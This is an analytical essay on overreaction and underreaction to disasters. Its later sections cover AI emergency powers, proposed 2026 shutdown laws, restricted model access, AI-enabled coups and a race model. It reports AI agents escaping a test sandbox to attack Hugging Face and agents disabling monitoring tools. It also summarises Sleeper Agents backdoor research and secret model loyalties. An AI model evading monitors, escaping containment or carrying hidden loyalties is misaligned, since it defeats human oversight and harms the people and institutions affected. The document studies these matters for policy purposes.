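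The effect of avoiding a danger also depends on what people do instead. After bombs killed about 200 people on trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but Gigerenzer notes that they also drove less, and road deaths fell. After the July 2005 bombings in London, people who avoided the Underground cycled more, and cyclist casualties rose by about 15% over six months.

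Most of this reaction came from the public rather than from governments. Policy contributed a little, because new security checks made flying slower. In an earlier paper, Blalock and his co-authors estimated that screening checked baggage cut passenger numbers by about 6%.

The American government's largest response was military. In 2021 the Costs of War project at Brown University estimated that the wars that followed the attacks had directly killed about 900,000 people and cost the United States about $8 trillion. Many armies and militias did the killing, and one of the largest wars was in Iraq, whose government had no part in the attacks. But even if only a tenth of those deaths are due to the American response, it killed about 30 times as many people as the attacks did. It may have prevented other attacks, but it would have had to prevent a great many to save more lives than it took.

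### Nuclear closures after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and several reactors melted down. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation has found no damage to residents' health that it can attribute directly to the radiation. Officials in Fukushima prefecture attribute more than 2,300 deaths to the upheaval after the disaster. Many of the dead were old or ill and had left hospitals and care homes in a hurry, though the tsunami would have forced some out anyway.

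By May 2012, Japan had taken all its reactors offline in response to the Fukushima accident. They had supplied about 30% of its electricity, and the fossil fuels that replaced them cost more. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that the higher prices led people to use less electricity, which increased deaths in very cold weather. It estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014, and concluded that the closures had contributed to more deaths than the accident.

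That conclusion is less secure than the finding about cold weather. Neidell and his co-authors counted 1,232 deaths from the evacuation, and the official count has since risen well above that. But the 21 cities they studied held only about a quarter of Japan's population, so the national effect of the higher prices was probably larger. When a journal published the research in 2021, the abstract no longer compared the closures with the accident.

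*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) arrives at a much higher number by including the government's campaigns to save electricity. Each region's target depended on how much nuclear power it had lost. Tokyo's target in the summer of 2011 was 15%, while Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, had none. The government asked people to use fans where they could and to set air conditioners no lower than 28°C. In the Tokyo area and the northeast, the average setting rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C in the first summer.

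He and Tanaka compared how many people died at a given temperature in places and years with different targets. Hot days became deadlier where the targets were higher, and they estimate that the campaigns led to nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year. The estimate would be too high if heat had become more dangerous in those regions for some unrelated reason. It also conflicts with the finding by Neidell and his co-authors that higher prices did not increase deaths in summer. He and Tanaka argue that prices account for only 10 to 30% of the fall in electricity use, so a study of prices misses the effects of most of the reduction.

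If He and Tanaka are right, much of the harm came from a campaign urging people to use less air conditioning. Japan might have closed the same reactors and still prevented many of the deaths by telling elderly people to ignore the campaign.

Germany closed reactors too, although no tsunami threatened them. It had 17 in March 2011, shut eight within months and closed the last three in April 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated the cost in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022). They trained a statistical model on hourly power plant records to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the missing electricity. An early version of the paper estimated that the extra air pollution caused about 1,100 deaths a year. The published version estimates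 the total cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to the pollution.

The German estimate depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the closures made Germany build wind and solar farms faster, the true cost is lower. Germany had also planned since 2002 to give up nuclear power and had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before the accident, so part of its reaction was a return to the earlier plan. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha conclude that policymakers would have had to overestimate the danger of an accident considerably to think the closures were worth the cost. Opponents of nuclear power also count the burden of storing its waste, which is hard to price.

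Carlsmith draws on the same history when he discusses how people might respond to power-seeking AI systems. He says that nuclear accidents contributed to "plausibly net-harmful" reductions in nuclear power in countries like the United States, though he describes this in a footnote as his impression and offers no estimate. American utilities had already cut reactor orders from dozens a year in the early 1970s to a handful before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so rising costs and weaker demand explain part of the decline. Carlsmith mentions the accidents mainly to show that people can hold back from a profitable technology. This precedent suggests that governments may be willing to restrict AI, but that they may do it badly.

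### When governments do too little

Governments have overreacted to some disasters by closing nuclear plants or going to war, but they also often fail to prepare for dangers they have seen for themselves. The United States handed out most of the protective masks in its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not fully replaced them when Covid-19 arrived in 2020.

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that Covid-19 caused about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. In 2022 the WHO and the World Bank estimated that preparing for the next pandemic would take another $10.5 billion a year in international funding. The fund governments set up for this raised about $2 billion in its first two years. The White House proposed a $65 billion preparedness plan in 2021, but Congress funded little of it. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but put off deciding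 how countries would share virus samples and the vaccines made from them.

Some preparations did improve. Scientists can now design a vaccine within days of reading a virus's genetic code, and many cities test sewage for infections. Many people also think governments overreacted to Covid-19 in some ways, for example by keeping schools closed too long. Governments can overreact to a disaster in some ways and underreact to it in others.

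Voters may be part of the reason for weak preparation. In a 2009 study of American elections, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a much stronger motive to act after a disaster than before it.

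Carlsmith's example of underreaction is climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, senior officials began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and scientists were approaching a consensus in the 1980s. More than 30 years later, the problem was still getting worse. Carlsmith blames the number of countries and companies involved, some of which deny the evidence, and says that those who cause the damage suffer little of it. AI developers have similar incentives, because a company that takes a risk keeps the profit but shares the danger with everyone else.

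He also points out that harm from AI might be more immediate, more direct and easier to trace to its source than harm from climate change. Those differences would make a strong response more likely. There has been no single day on which climate change killed thousands of people and everyone knew why, so it is weak evidence of how governments react to a shock. It is a better guide to episodes like those of 2026, which exposed a problem without killing anyone. An episode that blacked out a large city would be more like a nuclear accident.

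### Judging a response to AI

Judging whether a government has overreacted to an AI episode requires an estimate of the remaining danger. Suppose a year-long ban on training the most capable models costs $1 trillion, and the catastrophe it is meant to prevent would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year. The ban is worth its cost only if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by at least one percentage point. Two people who agree on every detail of the episode could therefore disagree about the ban. Someone who puts the chance at 0.5% would consider the ban an overreaction even if it removed the risk entirely, while someone who puts it at 20% would consider it worthwhile if it removed a twentieth of the risk.

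If the catastrophe were human extinction, $100 trillion would be far too low, and even a tiny reduction in risk could seem to justify almost any cost. But an expensive ban could also increase the risk, for instance by starting a conflict over who must obey it. If we assume the ban can only help, we will be too quick to favor it.

An American vaccination campaign shows how hard it is to judge how strongly to respond to a threat, even afterwards. In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. Experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and the government vaccinated about 45 million people, but the pandemic never came. The government stopped the campaign in December, after doctors noticed cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people who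 received it, or about 450 in all.

With hindsight the campaign was an overreaction. It is harder to say whether it was one given what officials knew in March 1976, because a small chance of millions of deaths can justify an expensive precaution that turns out to be unnecessary. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the campaign for the government, criticised officials for treating making the vaccine and giving it to everyone as a single decision. Officials could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread. The equivalent for AI would be to prepare a way of shutting down large computing centres, but not to use it in response to the first alarming episode.

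People who fear overreaction to AI tend to cite nuclear power, and people who fear underreaction tend to cite climate change or pandemics. Each comparison assumes an answer to the disputed question of how dangerous AI is. Nuclear power is a good example of overreaction only because it has turned out to be much safer than coal. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a total of about 14,000 years, so analysts could compare accident rates with fears. No such record exists for AI systems more capable than any yet built, and they may not behave well even if weaker systems do.

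Successful precautions also leave little evidence that they were needed. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that stored years as two digits. Few serious failures followed, and people still disagree about whether the spending prevented a disaster or was largely unnecessary. If a government restricted AI and nothing went wrong, supporters and opponents of the restrictions could both claim to have been right.

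Some responses are bad at any level of danger, though, because they don't address the cause of the episode. Nearly all the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model. A law that banned public chatbots but not companies' internal tests would have been a great loss to chatbot users and would not have stopped the attack. Someone who thinks AI is harmless and someone who expects it to cause human extinction could both oppose that law.

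### When an overreaction becomes a catastrophe

None of the responses to the September 2001 attacks or Fukushima came close to a global catastrophe. Even the highest estimate for Japan, nearly 7,710 deaths a year, is less than 1% of the deaths the country normally has in a year. The harm stayed limited because it fell mostly on the country that reacted or the ones it attacked, no great power fought the United States in the wars that followed, and governments could change course. Japan, for example, began restarting reactors in 2015 under new safety rules.

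On 28 June 1914, a Bosnian Serb nationalist killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo, and police arrested him on the spot. Austria-Hungary waited almost a month before sending Serbia an ultimatum, then declared war on 28 July. Within a week, Germany, Russia, France and Britain had joined the war. It killed about nine million soldiers and millions of civilians. Historians still disagree about whether a great war would have come without the assassination.

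After the assassination in Sarajevo, Austria-Hungary could not confine the conflict to Serbia because both countries had powerful allies. Military plans also depended on railway timetables, so a state that waited for its rivals to calm down risked fighting at a disadvantage. An AI episode that did no more direct damage than the assassination could set off a similar escalation if nuclear-armed states were already close to war and each thought that waiting was dangerous.

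Without a war, a response to AI power-seeking would be catastrophic only if it cut off something billions of people depend on, such as electricity or food, for longer than their reserves last. A global internet shutdown might do this if governments kept it in place for months or could not restart what they had switched off. A ban on new AI models would not, because people already live without them.

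No overreaction has ever ended civilisation, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that none could, because nobody would be here to record one that did. History is a better guide to smaller disasters, which leave survivors. It suggests that most overreactions waste money, some kill thousands of people, and the worst are wars.

Most of the mistakes described here also became less harmful over time because people were free to correct them. Frightened travellers went back to flying, and voters and courts could challenge a bad law. Correcting mistakes becomes harder if a government uses the crisis to take emergency powers, because the people who would have to admit the mistake may also benefit from it.

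## Emergency powers and concentrated control of AI

Emergency powers are extra authority that law or practice gives a government during a crisis. They usually let the executive act without waiting for parliament or the courts, on the understanding that this will end when the crisis does. After a contained AI episode, a government could turn them into lasting power in four steps:

1. Declaration. The government declares an emergency, perhaps while engineers are still searching for copies of the system.
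2. Transfer of authority. The executive gains powers it normally lacks, such as seizing data centres, blocking websites or holding people without trial.
3. Renewal. Engineers contain the system, but the government says the danger is not over and extends the emergency.
4. Normal use. Officials begin using the powers against ordinary crime or political opponents, or parliament writes them into permanent law.

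France went through a mild version of this after terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris in November 2015. The government declared a state of emergency that night, which allowed house arrests and searches of homes without a judge's approval. Parliament extended it six times. When it ended almost two years later, a new law had made weaker versions of several of its powers permanent. France remained a democracy, so a government can complete all four steps without becoming a dictatorship.

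Governments might find it easier to justify renewing emergency powers after an AI episode than after a flood. People can see when the water has gone down, but nobody can prove that no copy of an escaped system survives on a computer somewhere. A government that wanted to keep its powers could cite that possibility for years, and sometimes a copy might in fact have survived.

The same episode could also give a company lasting power if its strongest models seem too dangerous to release and it therefore keeps them for itself and a few chosen customers.

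### The record of states of emergency

Governments often declare emergencies. *State of Emergency* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) counts at least 137 countries that did so between 1985 and 2019. In early May 2020, 99 countries were under a state of emergency because of Covid-19. Emergencies are so common that most cannot have ended a democracy.

States of emergency may still make democratic decline more likely. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020; published in *Comparative Politics* in 2021) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version, described in the pair's Good Authority article *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), put the figure at 59%. That version used ratings by country experts, which showed 54 cases of democracies eroding substantially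 or breaking down, and adjusted for factors such as economic development and inequality.

Both percentages are relative. If a democracy had a 2% chance of starting to decline in a normal year, a 75% increase would raise it to 3.5%. Lührmann and Rooney also reported in 2019 that 86% of the declines that coincided with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy. This figure leaves out every emergency during which democracy didn't decline, so it isn't the share of all emergencies that end in collapse.

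The bigger difficulty is reverse causation. A leader who already plans to dismantle democracy has a good reason to declare an emergency, so democratic decline may cause the emergency. Lührmann and Rooney's main example is Turkey, where President Erdoğan declared a state of emergency after a failed coup in July 2016. According to Good Authority, his government then jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. But Erdoğan had been weakening the courts and the press for years before the coup attempt, and Turkish democracy might have declined about as much without the emergency, only more slowly. A crisis can also cause both the emergency and the decline, since a coup attempt damages a democracy whether or not anyone declares an emergency. Adjusting for income and inequality doesn't rule out reverse causation or separate the effect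 of the emergency from that of the crisis.

In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied established democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found a link between democratic decline and emergencies declared over man-made domestic events, but no link for natural disasters. If emergency powers alone caused the decline, it should follow floods and earthquakes too, so the difference is some evidence that much depends on the political conflict behind the declaration. An AI episode would be man-made, but if it were plainly an accident and the government had no domestic enemy to blame, the political effects might be more like those of a flood.

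A leader can use even a natural disaster to gain power. In 1930, a hurricane struck the Dominican Republic just after Rafael Trujillo became president. He used the disaster to seize bank accounts, raise emergency taxes and impose martial law, and he went on to rule for three decades.

Terrorism may be a closer precedent for an AI attack than a hurricane is. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. More terrorist incidents made a state of emergency more likely, and once a government had declared one, repression generally increased substantially. Countries under a state of emergency were more likely to suffer further attacks. That could mean emergencies do little to stop terrorism, or only that governments declare them where they correctly expect more violence.

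Constitutional limits seem to help, though governments often find ways around them. In *State of Emergency*, Bjørnskov and Voigt report that the more extra power an emergency gives the executive, the longer countries take to return to their previous condition. They also find that executive decrees can substitute for a state of emergency, so a government that faces strict limits on one may turn to the other. Sometimes governments break the rules. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) identified 115 unlawful declarations out of 853, about 13%. Unlawful declarations were more likely where a second chamber of parliament had to approve a state of emergency, perhaps because governments that expect the chamber to refuse declare one without asking.

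A government may not need to declare an emergency to gain lasting new powers after an episode of AI power-seeking. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, considers three ways terrorism could weaken a democracy: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus, and populist politics hostile to opposition. It tentatively concludes that the last two matter most. After an AI episode, a government might start searching private network traffic for escaped agents and keeping a register of everyone who rents a lot of computing power. Both measures would be useful against journalists as well as AI agents, and both could continue for decades under ordinary law.

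### The shutdown proposals of 2026

As of early December 2026, neither Congress nor California has given officials a specific power to shut down a dangerous AI model, though both are considering it.

The most detailed federal proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act. According to congressional records, its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack brought attention to an existing idea. The draft on the website of the bill's main sponsor, the Democrat Ted Lieu, is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced that it had had an intruder, although Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI’s ‘rogue’ AI incident* reported that the attack had prompted the bill. By 5 October at least 11 other members from both parties had signed on, according to the tracking service PolicyRisk, which listed no votes. The bill will lapse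 unless it passes by 3 January, when the current Congress ends.

U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict a model, cut off its users or shut it down. The Secretary would act through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill covers models that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, if a company offers them to others and earns at least $500 million a year from them. The Secretary could issue an order after any of these events, as long as it happened outside a structured test:

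- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

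Under the bill, a loss-of-control scenario need not involve any harm, so the term covers some trivial misbehaviour. Two of OpenAI's agents disabled monitoring tools during coding jobs in October, and that might have been enough for an order. The July attack, which made the bill famous, might not have been, because it began in a structured test. Lawyers could argue that the test ended once the agents left their sandbox. But nearly all of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not offer to anyone, so the company might not count as a "covered entity" for that model. The Secretary could change the definition of "covered entity" by rule.

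A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. The Secretary would have five days to answer, silence would count as a refusal, and the company would have to obey the order in the meantime. It could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. Orders would have to be proportionate, and the Secretary would have to report them to Congress, but the bill sets no expiration date for them.

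Disobeying an order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A company that earned more than that from the affected models would lose more revenue by obeying a total shutdown than it would pay in fines. For the largest developers, the stronger threat is that the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin relied on an anonymous contact rather than CISA for his television remarks about November's outages. The bill would require him to work through CISA, but CISA's director reports to him, and nobody outside the government would have to confirm that an incident had happened.

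California's plan follows a 2024 bill, vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom, that would have required the largest developers to build a kill switch. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he reversed course in September in response to the year's break-ins by AI agents. He asked state agencies for recommendations and presented them on 18 November. They include a shutdown power and a power to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its successor without human input, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

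Under the plan, state officials could halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. The power is for cases where a company refuses to contain its system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

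Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted a bill and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. The legislature returns on 7 December, so it would have a little over two weeks. By comparison, Britain spent about ten weeks on the Dangerous Dogs Act. California's lawmakers are not starting from nothing, though, because the state has been arguing about a kill switch since 2024.

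A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, exists only as an outline that three members of Congress published on 19 November. It would create a federal power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on a risk-management blog, objects that neither this phrase nor California's term "emergency" specifies what evidence would be enough.

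President Trump took a different approach on 4 October, when he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the group will review how agencies learn of AI-related hacks and failures, and how the government could respond better, including with powers it already has. The group's first report is due within 120 days, around the start of February. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* notes that Trump has not said what powers the group itself will have.

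| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could order a shutdown | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | State officials | Nobody, as far as Trump has said |
| Trigger | One of four kinds of incident | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing human control | None announced |
| Review | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court | A court, which can suspend the order | None announced |
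| End of the order | No fixed date | When the imminent danger has passed | Not applicable |
| Status in early December 2026 | Bill, not passed | Newsom has drafted a bill, not passed | Exists by presidential announcement |

The Force's review of existing powers could matter more than either shutdown proposal. American presidents already have many emergency powers, many of them older than the internet. A 1934 law lets a president take control of communications facilities or close them during a war or a threat of war. National emergencies expire after a year unless the president renews them, and successive presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 for more than 45 years. That emergency mainly supports economic sanctions and has done little damage to American democracy, but it shows that the yearly deadline does little to limit emergencies when a president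 can renew them just by signing a notice.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Super Intelligence Force has no lasting strategy backed by Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff, so Congress may struggle to learn what advice it gives in a crisis.

### Triggers and time limits

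The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, wants legislatures to limit AI emergency powers, mainly those of state governors, before anyone uses them. Lawmakers wrote many state emergency laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but often defined a disaster broadly enough to include any man-made event that threatens life or property. Many of these laws let a governor who has declared an emergency suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. Cato fears that public alarm about AI will make such declarations seem normal before there is any real emergency.

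One proposal would require an objective trigger for declaring an AI emergency, such as technical experts independent of the company involved finding that an AI system has disrupted the power grid. Public anxiety or a company's own warning would not be enough. A declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days, and every renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The law would also list which powers apply to AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping ones, such as taking property.

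Cato's evidence comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. In October 2020, Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely. In 2021, Pennsylvania voters amended the state constitution so that an emergency ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Both states set their limits only after their governors had used the powers for months, which Cato says made the reforms more partisan than they needed to be.

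Within days of the ruling, Michigan's health department reissued many of the governor's rules under a separate public health law. This supports Cato's general worry but also shows a weakness in its remedy. Limiting one emergency statute does little if another allows the same thing, much as Bjørnskov and Voigt found with decrees. Whether the Michigan rules were good policy is a separate question, and many people who disliked the governor's powers would have accepted the same rules from the legislature.

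Supporters of a kill switch think having no way to stop a system is more dangerous. A statement that Rep. Ted Lieu's office published with the bill points out that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down when something goes wrong, and urges Congress to act before a crisis forces it to. Lieu compares an AI kill switch to those on factory machines and jet skis, according to Financial Express. This comparison slightly understates the bill's risks, because a jet ski's rider uses the switch to stop one machine, whereas a federal order could stop a model that thousands of hospitals and businesses rely on. The bill does direct the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules for shutdowns.

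A better argument for the bill is that a government facing a runaway system will act whether or not it has a suitable law. If its only tools are a general emergency declaration and a seventy- or ninety-year-old statute, it will probably claim more power than it needs. A law that lets it shut down one company's model, and nothing else, gives it less reason to shut down the internet or take over the company. OpenAI's staff let a test continue in June despite an alert, which also suggests that developers cannot always be left to decide for themselves.

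Most of Cato's limits are compatible with that argument. An official could order a shutdown in the first hour and still have to produce an independent finding within a few days, and the order could expire after two weeks unless a court or legislature renewed it. A stricter version would require a judge's approval first, as police usually need a warrant before a search. That would protect companies better, but the July agents needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator rights at Hugging Face. Against an attack that fast, review within days is more realistic than approval in advance. The Kill Switch Act could add an expiry date for shutdown orders without slowing the first response.

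### Reserving the strongest models for a few

A shutdown takes a model away from everyone. Companies have also responded to dangerous abilities by restricting a model to selected users, in which case the abilities still exist and the company decides who can use them.

OpenAI said on 1 September that its model GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. The company said it would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, according to Axios in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Other customers get a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Anthropic has restricted access to Claude Mythos 5. Without its safeguards, that model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" trying to make chemical or biological weapons, the company wrote in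 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Both companies had reason to restrict their models even without the Hugging Face attack, because models with such abilities would be dangerous if criminals used them, even if the models never escaped. But the attack made restrictions easier to defend, and a worse one would make them easier still. Restrictions are also sensible in many cases, since giving everyone Astra's full hacking abilities would help thieves and spies as well as the people trying to stop them.

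Limiting access to a list of trusted users first harms defenders who are not on it. Safeguards hindered Hugging Face's investigators in July, and such a list would have fixed that only if the company had been on it before the attack. OpenAI plans to widen access to Astra's cyber abilities over time, which would reduce the problem.

A longer restriction could create a large and lasting gap between insiders and everyone else. Suppose, for illustration, that the best models double in some useful ability every six months. Outsiders who get each model a year late always have a quarter of the ability that insiders have. If an alarming episode persuades the developer to hold each model back for two years, outsiders have only a sixteenth. The gap would widen this way even if the developer's research did not speed up.

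Two years is a long time for a company to give up revenue, and a competitor might release a similar model first. Freely downloadable models also limit how long anyone can keep an ability to themselves. These pressures weaken if a government bans everyone from releasing such models, because no company then loses customers by holding back.

### How AI could make a coup easier

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) explains why exclusive access to AI could threaten democracy. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers, police and civil servants, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group might be able to take power and keep it without that cooperation.

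Emergency powers are harder to abuse when soldiers and police can refuse or delay orders. In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down within about three hours, partly because many soldiers and police officers were slow to carry out their orders. Machines that followed every order from the president would have cleared the building. Yoon withdrew the decree before dawn, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

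Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A contained episode could make the danger worse in each case.

The first is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow only that leader's orders, including illegal ones. After an episode in which AI agents pursued goals of their own, many people would want AI that does exactly what its commander says. Such a system might well be less likely to escape, but it would also be less likely to refuse an order to arrest the opposition.

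AI can also have secret loyalties. An insider could train a model to behave normally until it had a chance to help the insider take power. If armed forces and government departments then adopted the model, they would unknowingly be relying on a system loyal to the insider. Experiments suggest that such loyalties could be hard to remove. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. The behaviour was far simpler than loyalty to a plotter, and the researchers had planted it deliberately to study it. An insider might find it easier to plant a loyalty after an episode, when a small team with security clearance might have to retrain a model quickly, with fewer colleagues than usual checking the work.

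Exclusive access is the most direct consequence of keeping models restricted. Davidson and his co-authors worry especially about AI that can do AI research. The first project to have it could turn a small lead into a large one within months, and its leaders could then set vast numbers of copies to work on cyberattacks, weapons design or political strategy. Outsiders might not know these abilities existed. Safeguards on the version customers use would not protect anyone if the leaders used a version without them.

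*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, whoever asks. It also recommends checking AI for secret loyalties and giving several independent groups access to the most powerful abilities. Sharing access conflicts with the usual reaction to a dangerous model, which is to restrict access to as few people as possible. As a compromise, a legislature's own experts and a second agency could, for example, have access to Astra's full abilities without the company releasing them to the public.

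No one has carried out a coup in this way, and the systems of 2026 could not replace an army. A company that tried would also face a government with soldiers, and probably rivals with AI almost as good as its own. The argument applies if AI becomes much more capable while fewer people control it. It is strongest where a company's leaders work with a head of state, because together they would have both the models and legal authority over the armed forces.

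### Stopping systems and commanding them

A narrow shutdown power is a poor tool for taking over a country. Using it leaves officials with a model that nobody can run, and they still need soldiers and civil servants to enforce everything else they want. They could abuse the power, though. For instance, they could suspend a model a week before an election because an opposition campaign relied on it, or threaten a company with a shutdown until it did them a favour. The Kill Switch Act has no expiry date, which would make the threat worse. But voters could remove those officials at a later election, and a court could overturn the order.

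Control over the most capable AI systems is the more plausible way to gain lasting rule, because those systems could do the work of people who would otherwise refuse to cooperate. The systems could also help a ruler watch for plots and prevent a future election from being fair. A dictatorship supported this way might outlive its founder, but whether it could last long enough to count as an existential catastrophe depends on many other factors.

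A shutdown power could still help someone gain that control. After a frightening episode, a government might order every private developer to stop work on its strongest models but let its own project continue, on the grounds that someone must be able to find and fight escaped systems. The public might well approve. Within a year or two, the government's project could be far ahead of any other, with no competitor able to notice or resist misuse.

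The Kill Switch Act as worded would allow such an arrangement, although nothing suggests that Lieu and Moran intend it. The bill applies to organisations that earn at least $500 million a year from a model they offer to others, so it would not cover a secret military system with no customers. California's proposed cap on AI that designs its successors would have a similar gap if it applied to companies but not to the federal government, which a state has little power to regulate. Congress could close the gap by applying the same triggers to government projects and letting a court, rather than the president, decide on any exemption.

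## Effects on the AI race

A shutdown order that applied to only some developers would change who is ahead in AI, but a contained episode can do so without one. Suppose a company's agents break into a bank and the company stops them within days. A rival might decide that such agents are too dangerous to rush. It might also decide that the company is further ahead than anyone had thought, or that a month of repairs and official inquiries is a good time to overtake it. The episode could therefore weaken or strengthen race dynamics, in which each developer or state accepts more risk for fear of falling behind.

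### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this competition. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level: that team's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

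Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and know each other's position, the trailing team can win only by cutting its safety to just under s − 0.2, where s is the leader's safety level. Winning would then be worth about s − 0.2 to the trailing team, and losing would be worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The two are equal when s = 0.2/e, and the trailing team will undercut the leader if s is any higher. With full enmity (e = 1), the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without being undercut, so the chance of disaster is 80%. That chance falls to 60% if either enmity falls to 0.5 or the lead grows to 0.4.

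Armstrong and colleagues average over all the capabilities the teams might have. For two teams, the chance of disaster is

- 1 − μ/(2e) if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own (and zero once μ reaches 2e);
- 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + e)) if each team knows only its own, for μ up to 1 + e;
- 1 − μ/(3e) if everyone knows everything, for μ up to e, with (μ − e)³/(3eμ²) added above that.

The table sets μ = 1, which makes the largest possible gap in capability worth as much as dropping every precaution.

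| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. For example, when the importance of capability (μ) is 5 and enmity (e) is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and the best of five is rarely weak.

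The risk is always lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team that doesn't know has less reason to gamble than one that knows it is weak or has a rival close behind. If teams already know their own positions, also knowing their rivals' can raise or lower the risk, depending on the other parameters. It lowers the risk in the table when enmity is 0.5, but raises it from 33% to 42% with two teams, full enmity and μ = 2.

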